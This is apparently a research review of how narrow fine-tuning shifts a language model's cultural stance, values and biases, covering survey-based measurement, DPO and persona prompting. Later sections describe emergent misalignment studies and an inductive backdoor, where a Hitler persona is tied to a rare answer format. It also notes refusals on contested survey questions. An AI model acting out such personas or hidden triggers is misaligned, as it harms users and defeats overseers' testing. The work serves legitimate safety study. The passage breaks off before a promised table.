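# Side effects of narrow fine-tuning on a language model's values, biases and cultural stance

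## Fine-tuning, and what is meant by a model's values, biases and cultural stance

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish language model, on survey answers from five groups of Americans. They then tested it on a question about the importance of God that was not in the training data. The distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents shrank by an average of 16.8% for the five American groups, but grew by 251% for Chinese men aged 65 or over with little schooling.

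Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The dataset is often narrow, meaning that it covers one task, subject or group in a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A side effect is an unintended change in behaviour that the fine-tuning causes. For example, none of the 1,180 examples used to fine-tune Bielik came from a Chinese respondent, yet the model's answers for Chinese people changed more than its answers for the Americans it was supposed to match.

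### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model computes how probable each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a given text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. It has also learned from whatever people write, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

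Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and its weights are adjusted according to their scores. If the developer releases the weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune the model further. This later fine-tuning mostly uses the same methods as post-training, but with far less data.

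SFT raises the probability of a given answer. Its loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer the dataset supplies, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the probability of one supplied answer rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22. The other answers to that prompt must then lose a total of 0.6 in probability, but the formula does not determine which ones lose it. It also has no term for prompts outside the dataset. The same weights produce the answers for an American and for a Chinese pensioner, and the loss does not prevent the second set of answers from changing when the first does.

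Preference training starts from comparisons: for a prompt $x$, a person or another model has marked the answer $y_w$ as better than the answer $y_l$. The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to score preferred answers higher, and then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it began. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. It rests on a known result about which model strikes the best balance between a reward $r$ and closeness to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

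$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling, by a factor that depends on the prompt, so that the probabilities sum to one; $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. The loss becomes

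$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the preferred answer's probability in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the reference model, a frozen copy normally taken right after SFT. Its logarithm is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. The ratio $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the scaled difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1, the implied probability that the preferred answer wins the comparison. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls as the probability rises.

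At the start of training both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ thus achieves more of the reduction with a small departure from the reference, which keeps the model closer to it. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, and a pair whose answers differ just in length or tone carries almost no information about values.

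Many people who fine-tune on a small budget train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The adapter has so few weights that Czolgowski and Iyasele trained one for Bielik in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Values, bias and cultural stance as patterns in answers

Researchers who write about a model's values nearly always mean something they can count. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to a model and collected five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on immigration is the average probability of each of those three positions. In this report, "values" likewise means a regular pattern in a model's answers to questions that call for a judgement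 rather than a fact.

Bias is a systematic tilt for or against a social group, as measured by a stated test. One such test is BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an item in which two women, whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds, arrive at a courthouse for a hearing, and the question is which of them abstains from drugs. Nothing in the text indicates the answer. A model that keeps choosing by the name has a bias on this test, but may have none on another. Czolgowski and Iyasele also use "bias" for the distance between a model's answers and a population's answers, which this report covers under the next term.

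A model's cultural stance is the pattern of its answers to questions of value on which human populations differ. Researchers usually compare these answers with the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in more than 90 countries the same questions since 1981. In its latest wave, respondents rated the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10, and the average was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. Researchers can ask a model such questions directly or add a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a person of a given country, age, sex or education level. In both cases, they can measure how far the model's answers are from each population's.

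None of these definitions requires that the model believe anything. Whether it does is an open question, though *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. But a survey score is weak evidence for a belief, because it can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models and found that in 42% of valid model-question pairs, variation from random sampling and rewording exceeded the differences between models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also questions whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. A fine-tune that shifts a survey score has changed some answers, but separate evidence is needed to show how much else it has changed.

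### Three kinds of side effect

Bias spillover occurs when fine-tuning a model to reduce one bias changes another. For example, training meant to remove a bias against women can increase a bias against old people.

Fine-tuning a model towards one culture can change how well it matches others. The target group is the population that the fine-tuned model should match better, and the non-target groups are all the others it still has to represent. Bielik's Chinese personas were non-target groups. Fine-tuning can also do harm through cultural flattening, in which the model's answers for different groups become more alike.

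The remaining kind concerns general conduct and knowledge. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on about 475,000 culturally relevant examples from a general dataset. Its accuracy fell by 5.0 points on mathematics problems and 1.6 points on a knowledge test, while its score on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 points. The best-known case involving conduct is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

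The distinction matters because a test for one kind does not detect the others. A mathematics exam would not have revealed what happened to Bielik's Chinese personas, nor would a values survey have revealed Tiny Aya's loss of arithmetic skill.

### Where a model's existing stance comes from

Anyone who fine-tunes a released model starts with a stance it got from its makers. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to trace that stance through the stages of training. It compared the answers of nine Llama 2 and Mistral models, some before and some after post-training, with those of people in seven countries on 245 survey questions. The base version of Llama 2 gave answers that agreed slightly more with Nigerians' than with Americans', by 2.5%, while the chat version's agreed more with Americans', by 3.5%. The American lead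 over Jordan grew from 0.3% to 4.5%, and the lead over China from 1.4% to 3.1%. Agreement with Germans and Australians changed by about as much as agreement with Americans. These shifts are small and the models are now old, but similar trends held in every model family tested.

Ryan and colleagues also found a domain that post-training barely changed. They asked the reward model used to train a chatbot named Starling 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely followed American opinion polls. Even after training against that reward model, Starling ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers infer that preferences from pretraining survive on subjects that do not come up in preference training.

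Later work supports the view that pretraining has a lasting influence on a model's values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. One developer had built two of these models with the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" highest. They traced the difference back to the pretrained models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models already distinguish five kinds of moral concern internally, and that post-training selectively alters this structure rather than creating it.

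On subjects that the post-training data do cover, the stance of many assistants is a side effect of data chosen for another reason. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models through SFT on WildChat and Alpaca, two popular datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. Among the examples on the topics they studied, 72.3% of WildChat answers are neutral, while 67% of Alpaca answers are supportive. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca.

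Preference training shifted positions less, at least with standard data. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, and DPO moved no position by more than 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate. But SimPO, a related method, raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal. They argue that drift was small because the two answers in a standard pair seldom differ in values. When they built pairs that did differ, with the supportive answer marked as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53.

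Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions that, for example, most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100%. On questions the training covered, the models' answers became more lopsided than the data. On questions it did not cover, their answers moved in the same direction, but less. This qualifies the Starling result, because post-training can also change answers to questions outside its data, at least neighbouring ones in the same kind of survey.

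Post-training also narrows the range of answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model with three successive post-trained versions, using survey answers from twelve countries. The spread of the base model's answers was 1.22 times the human spread. After SFT it was 0.59 times, and it stayed at about 0.6 after preference training and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on individual respondents rose by less than one point. The base model's answers varied too much, but they were still closer to the human distributions than those of any later version. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which were plain text for the base model and in a chat format for the others. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) also reports much less variance, and larger average errors, in post-trained models than in base models of the same size.

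Post-training does not push every model in the same direction. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), which sets cultural norms against personal preferences, instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen more permissive of personal preference but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow cultural norms more. A developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to a model's cultural stance either. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's tests, the Chinese-built Qwen3-4B did worse on Chinese personas than on Slovak or American ones, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that American values persist in Chinese models.

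Sahu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training data, which they call the culture funnel. They used a language model to label 5.6 million texts and prompts by whether they had cultural content. The share that did was 65% in a pretraining dataset, 12% in an SFT dataset, 18% in a preference training dataset and 0.8% in a reasoning dataset. Much of the fall comes from mathematics, which makes up about two fifths of the SFT examples. The comparison is rough, because human annotators agreed only modestly on what counts as cultural, and because the pretraining sample had 10,000 documents for most languages and 100,000 for English, so an ordinary web crawl might score differently. The shares also describe what a model could learn from, not how it answers. They are still consistent with the other findings, since later training contains little that would maintain a varied stance.

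### Who fine-tunes for cultural reasons

National and regional model projects aim to build assistants that suit a particular population. Bielik comes from SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source initiative for Polish language technology, and AceGPT, backed by Saudi and Chinese institutions, serves Arabic speakers. Training a model in the local language does not guarantee that it will take the local cultural stance, because language is a poor proxy for culture, as Sahu and colleagues stress.

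Companies have a more practical motive. Pretraining is expensive, so start-ups, universities and open-source groups mostly post-train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the base model represents a country badly, a firm selling a chatbot or hiring tool there can try to correct that by fine-tuning. Czolgowski and Iyasele had such uses in mind, and warn that misrepresenting a group's opinions can lead to discrimination against it.

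Social scientists fine-tune models to stand in for survey respondents. According to Ziaei, simulated respondents let researchers try out a policy or questionnaire without the cost and delay of recruiting people. Side effects matter most in this use, because a simulated world survey has to keep every group distinct and preserve the disagreement within each. A chatbot for Polish users, by contrast, may still do its job if it misjudges elderly Chinese men.

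## Setting the target and deciding whether a prompt is enough

Before collecting any data, anyone adapting a model has to decide whose answers it should give. Without that target, there is no way to tell whether a change in the model's answers is an improvement or a side effect.

### Whose answers to match

The simplest target is a national average, which can mislead badly. For example, the American average for the importance of God is 6.7, but 39% chose 10 and a smaller cluster chose 1. A model that always answered 7 would come close to the average and match neither cluster.

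Disagreement within a country often follows social lines. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents into 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs. The most common answer was the same in every subgroup for only 49 of 214 questions. Asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor, people aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5 out of 10, while those aged 65 or over most often chose 10. Women aged 35 and over most often said they worried "very much" about a war involving their country, while men of every age most often said "not much". The subgroups differed most on religious questions and least on questions about trust and social ties.

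Survey researchers disagree about whether values vary more within countries or between them, but both kinds of variation matter for language models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Country explained about as much of the variation in the models' agreement with respondents as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and social characteristics together explained substantially more than either alone.

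A subgroup is therefore a better target than a whole country, but there is less data on it. Czolgowski and Iyasele built 72 personas by combining three countries, two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education. They dropped nine because fewer than ten real respondents fitted each description. For the smallest groups they kept, the 95% confidence interval for the distance between human and model answers was about 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with under 0.05 for groups of more than 300 people.

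The other choice is whether to match a group's most common answer or its whole spread of answers. The most common answer may be enough for a chatbot that only needs to respect local norms, but a simulated survey needs the spread. A developer may also decide not to match a population on some questions, such as the WVS question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a close match with survey answers does not make a model morally right.

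### Turning the World Values Survey into a test

In the latest wave of the WVS, interviewers questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, in the main local languages. Most answers are numbers on an ordered scale, which makes them easy to compare with a model's.

Czolgowski and Iyasele's procedure is typical. They gave the model a persona prompt and the question about God, and told it to reply with a single number. They repeated this 100 times for each persona, at a setting that lets the model's answer vary between runs. They then compared the distribution of replies with the answers of the real respondents who fitted the same description.

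The human survey data in this comparison also has weaknesses. Poland did not take part in the latest WVS wave, so Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks as a stand-in when they tested a Polish model. The answers are also several years old, although *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) defends them as among the most recent and comprehensive available. Combining the WVS with the European Values Study extends coverage to 92 countries, but *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes doubts about whether people in different countries understand the questions the same way.

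The questions and published results were probably also in the models' pretraining data. A model could then reproduce a country's figures in a test without using them in other contexts. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, checked GPT-3 for this and found that it could reproduce sentences from the website of a different survey, by the Pew Research Center. But its scores and its ranking of countries did not match the published results, so exposure had not led to accurate recall in that case. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly to reduce this risk. The survey's latest wave dates from 2023 and 2024, but it covers only Europe and Israel.

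### Measuring the distance

Counting how often a model picks the right option treats every miss alike, although "agree" is much closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is. The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. On a scale with $K$ options, let $F_P(k)$ be the share of people who chose option $k$ or a lower one, and let $F_Q(k)$ be the same share of the model's answers. The distance is the sum of the gaps between these cumulative shares:

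$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\big|, \qquad \hat{W}_1 = \frac{W_1}{K-1}$$

The sum stops before the last option because both shares are 1 there. Dividing by $K-1$, the largest possible total, gives the normalised distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for opposite ends of the scale. Here is an example with three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
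|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model answers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Human answers, cumulative | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Model answers, cumulative | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives a normalised distance of 0.25. Turning the human distribution into the model's would mean moving 40% of the answers up a step and 10% down a step, an average of half a step per person.

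Distances for different groups are hard to compare because many models give nearly the same answer every time. Such a model can match a group that mostly agrees but not one that is divided. Suppose that 90% of one group choose option 1 and 10% choose option 2, while another group splits 40%, 20% and 40% across three options. A model that always gives the same answer can achieve a normalised distance of at best 0.05 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. However, a wrong guess increases the distance more for the first group. If the model always chooses option 3, its distance is 0.95 for the first group and 0.50 for the second.

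This effect explains much of an odd result in Czolgowski and Iyasele's study. Before any fine-tuning, Bielik had an average distance of 0.173 for Chinese personas, 0.249 for Slovak ones and 0.288 for American ones, so it seemed most competent with Chinese culture. But 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, and their average was 2.8. A model that answered 1 every time would be only $(2.8-1)/9 = 0.20$ away from the Chinese population as a whole, and Bielik did little better than that. Czolgowski and Iyasele also attribute its low score to the shape of the distribution rather than to cultural competence. Qwen3-4B gave mostly high answers for Chinese personas, which put it much further away, at 0.436.

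The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, on American opinion polls, most of the models tested agreed best with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. We would expect this from models that answer almost at random. It is therefore safest to use the distance to compare the same group before and after a change, and to report the best fixed answer's score alongside it.

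### How far to trust a model's survey answers

A model's answer to a survey question is often unstable, although all of this assumes that it is reasonably stable. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions to five leading models of 2024 and early 2025, and reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it for every pair of countries.

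The tone of the instructions also affects the values a model expresses. Nguyen and Ahmad placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which condenses ten survey questions into two coordinates. One runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. When they made the instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions.

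Technical settings can change the verdict on a model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had a small Mistral model reason before each answer and measured the mean squared difference between its answers and American averages. The difference was 0.022 when the model sampled each word according to its probability, and 0.188 when it always took the most probable word. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. The first setting therefore makes the model look almost like a Western country, while the second puts it further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

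Libovický also found that a model can match a population's answers to individual questions well but match the correlations between those answers poorly. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, is more likely to say that mothers of small children should stay at home. In Mistral's best-scoring setting, the correlations between its answers differed more from the American pattern than those of any two human populations in the study differed from each other.

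Newer models still have this problem. Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer every time on 73% of questions, GPT-5.5 on 54% and DeepSeek V4 on only 15%. Opus 4.7 also refused about a fifth of the time, more than twice as often as its predecessor. Refusals are especially damaging because they cluster on contested subjects, where cultures differ most. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1-8B never answered the questions on abortion and homosexuality, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT never answered the one on national pride.

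One defence of these tests is that large patterns survive changes that leave a question's meaning alone. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expression half under neutral instructions, whether they came from America, Europe or China. Khan and colleagues also do not regard such tests as fundamentally invalid. A weaker defence is that people's answers, too, depend on the framing and order of questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges this but still expects a reliable measure to survive such changes when the meaning stays the same.

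Fine-tuning studies have a further advantage because they put the same questions to the same model before and after training. If a question's wording shifts the score equally both times, the effect cancels out. But training may change how the model reacts to the wording, so one prompt is not enough. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the prompts in advance, reporting at least one alternative and leaving out questions on which noise exceeds the differences between models. In their data, the last step would remove a median of four in ten questions per model. Libovický recommends letting the model reason first, drawing dozens of samples and using several measures. By these standards, a test on one question is fragile. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested only on the importance of God, a question on which noise exceeded the differences between models for five of Nguyen and Ahmad's twelve models.

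It is less clear whether survey answers predict what a model does in open-ended conversation. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on numerical survey answers, the improvement carried over only partly to free-form replies. Direct tests of behaviour are unstable too. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six value dimensions. Anyone building a chatbot still has to test it in conversation as well as with surveys.

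### What a prompt can achieve

The easiest way to change a model's cultural stance is to ask for a different one. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five GPT models released between 2020 and May 2024. Without any cultural instruction, all five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the cultural map. The researchers then told each model that it was a person born and living in a given country, repeating this for 107 countries and territories. With the three most recent models, the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81% of those countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance from them on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

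The average combines large improvements for some countries with large losses for others. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its default answers were already close to Finland's, and telling it to be Finnish moved them further away. Tao and colleagues found similar losses for Switzerland and Luxembourg.

These models are now outdated, but later work confirms the main result. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models and also used software to search for a better prompt. A second model proposed instructions, the software kept those that brought the answers closer to the human data for one set of countries, and the researchers tested the best one on other countries. The table gives average distances on the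 map, with results for the search method that worked best overall.

| Model | No country named | Simple country prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The best prompt at least halved the distance for every model. In Luther and Brown's *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which used a different questionnaire, naming a country moved seven of eight models closer to it, including at least one of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the eight were from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

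Prompting looks much weaker when it is judged against the full distribution of human answers. Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 combinations of country and language. Asking in the local language alone did not help, and three of the four models' answers moved slightly further from those of people interviewed in that language. Telling a model to answer as if it came from the country helped a little, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer usually helped more. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's average distance from the human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.312 to 0.293.

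The contrast with Eren and colleagues probably comes partly from the measure. The map compares national averages, which a model can match with one well-chosen answer per question. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with the whole spread of human answers, so no prompt could have brought the distance to zero. Their figures therefore understate the share of avoidable error that a prompt removes, but they still show where prompts fail. The gains were large on religion but small or negative on trust in institutions and on democracy. They were also larger for countries such as Jordan and India, which differ from the models' defaults in obvious ways, than for Britain, Canada and the United States.

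### When to change the weights

A prompt works only when someone supplies it. A company that runs its own chatbot can name a country in the hidden instructions of every conversation. A group that releases model weights for others to use cannot do this. Its model will take its default stance whenever users don't name a country, and changing that default requires training.

Prompts also rely on what the model has already learned, which is often little for groups smaller than a country. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was told to answer as a member of a Singaporean subgroup and picked that subgroup's most common answer only 57.4% of the time. Fine-tuning smaller models raised their accuracy on new combinations of traits by an average of 17.4%, though it widened some gaps between subgroups. Those models were given persona prompts both before and after training, as Bielik was, so fine-tuning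 improved on prompting alone.

If a model's answers vary too little, it is worth first trying a prompt that asks what percentage of a group would choose each option. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a comparison in which models did best with this kind of prompt, but often failed to reproduce the same percentages when they answered as one simulated person at a time. The method therefore suits a researcher who needs only the totals, but not one who needs individual respondents with consistent opinions. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) explores another option, describing a persona by its values.

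The strongest argument for starting with prompts is that their damage is easy to contain. The prompt that made GPT-4o's answers less Finnish affected only the conversations that contained it, and deleting it restores the old answers. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every group, and Ramezani and Xu found that it improved estimates for many countries but worsened estimates of English-speakers' moral norms. Fine-tuning is justified when the best of several prompts, including one that asks for a prediction, still leaves an error on the target group that clearly exceeds the variation from rewording the prompt, or when the model has to take the new stance without being told to.

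## Choosing the training data, and what it teaches beyond its subject

The subject of a fine-tuning dataset is a poor guide to its effects. Many different changes to the weights would make the answers in the dataset more likely, and some of those changes also alter the model's answers on subjects the dataset never mentions.

### Insecure code and the security-course control

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration in *Emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up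 by some of the same researchers, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. By this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate because the eight questions were chosen afterwards for their interesting results, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

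Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the effect. It also mattered whether the answer betrayed the user's trust or did what the user had asked.

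Later work suggests that the second control's data can also cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this security-course data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on sound code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the security-course data reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data rather than prevented it.

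The effect also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models separately on sound code and on insecure code, then had each complete 240 sentences, including one about what it would do after a betrayal. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. GPT-4o again became misaligned after training on insecure code. The table shows how much lower the open-weight models scored after training on insecure code than on sound code, in two training runs.

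| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect. Only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both runs, but this threshold does not hold for other kinds of bad data. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a recipe developed for bad advice and got misaligned answers 10% of the time from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and 6% of the time from a Llama model with 70 billion.

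In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model answered a request for ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are easier to miss when skimming the data. When correct and wrong answers were mixed, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code the figure was 75%.

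The form of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents with misaligned content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did, even across models. One possible reason is that the answers are examples of how the assistant itself behaves, rather than of what somebody else wrote.

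### Harmless facts that add up to a person

A dataset can change a model's outlook without containing anything wrong or harmful. In one experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name bird species using 208 now-obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model took on a 19th-century persona even on other subjects. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. They produced a strong effect in one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, by giving the old names only to a user called Michael and adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern names. The share of 19th-century answers to Michael rose from 8.1% to 71.9%, so adding ordinary examples does not always weaken the effect of unusual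 ones.

Another dataset consisted of 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. For instance, the assistant named Wagner as its favourite composer. Liking Wagner is harmless and common, but very few people fit all 90 answers. Each question also asked for the reply in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples without that format. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in the unusual format. In that format, 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned.

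A reviewer who judged each of those 90 examples separately would have been right to approve each one, but would have missed what they had in common. The ordinary examples did not remove the persona, and they helped tie it to a format that few testers would think to try.

### One-sided answers that spread to other subjects

Few developers would train a model on Hitler's biography by accident, but many have data with a mild political slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how such data affects a model. They wrote 200 questions on economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a free-market, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, and they mentioned no parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's automatic screening.

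After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on each set, the researchers asked it about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on a scale from right-wing to left-wing. The table shows the average shift on subjects outside the training data, for these sets and for three modelled on ordinary commercial uses.
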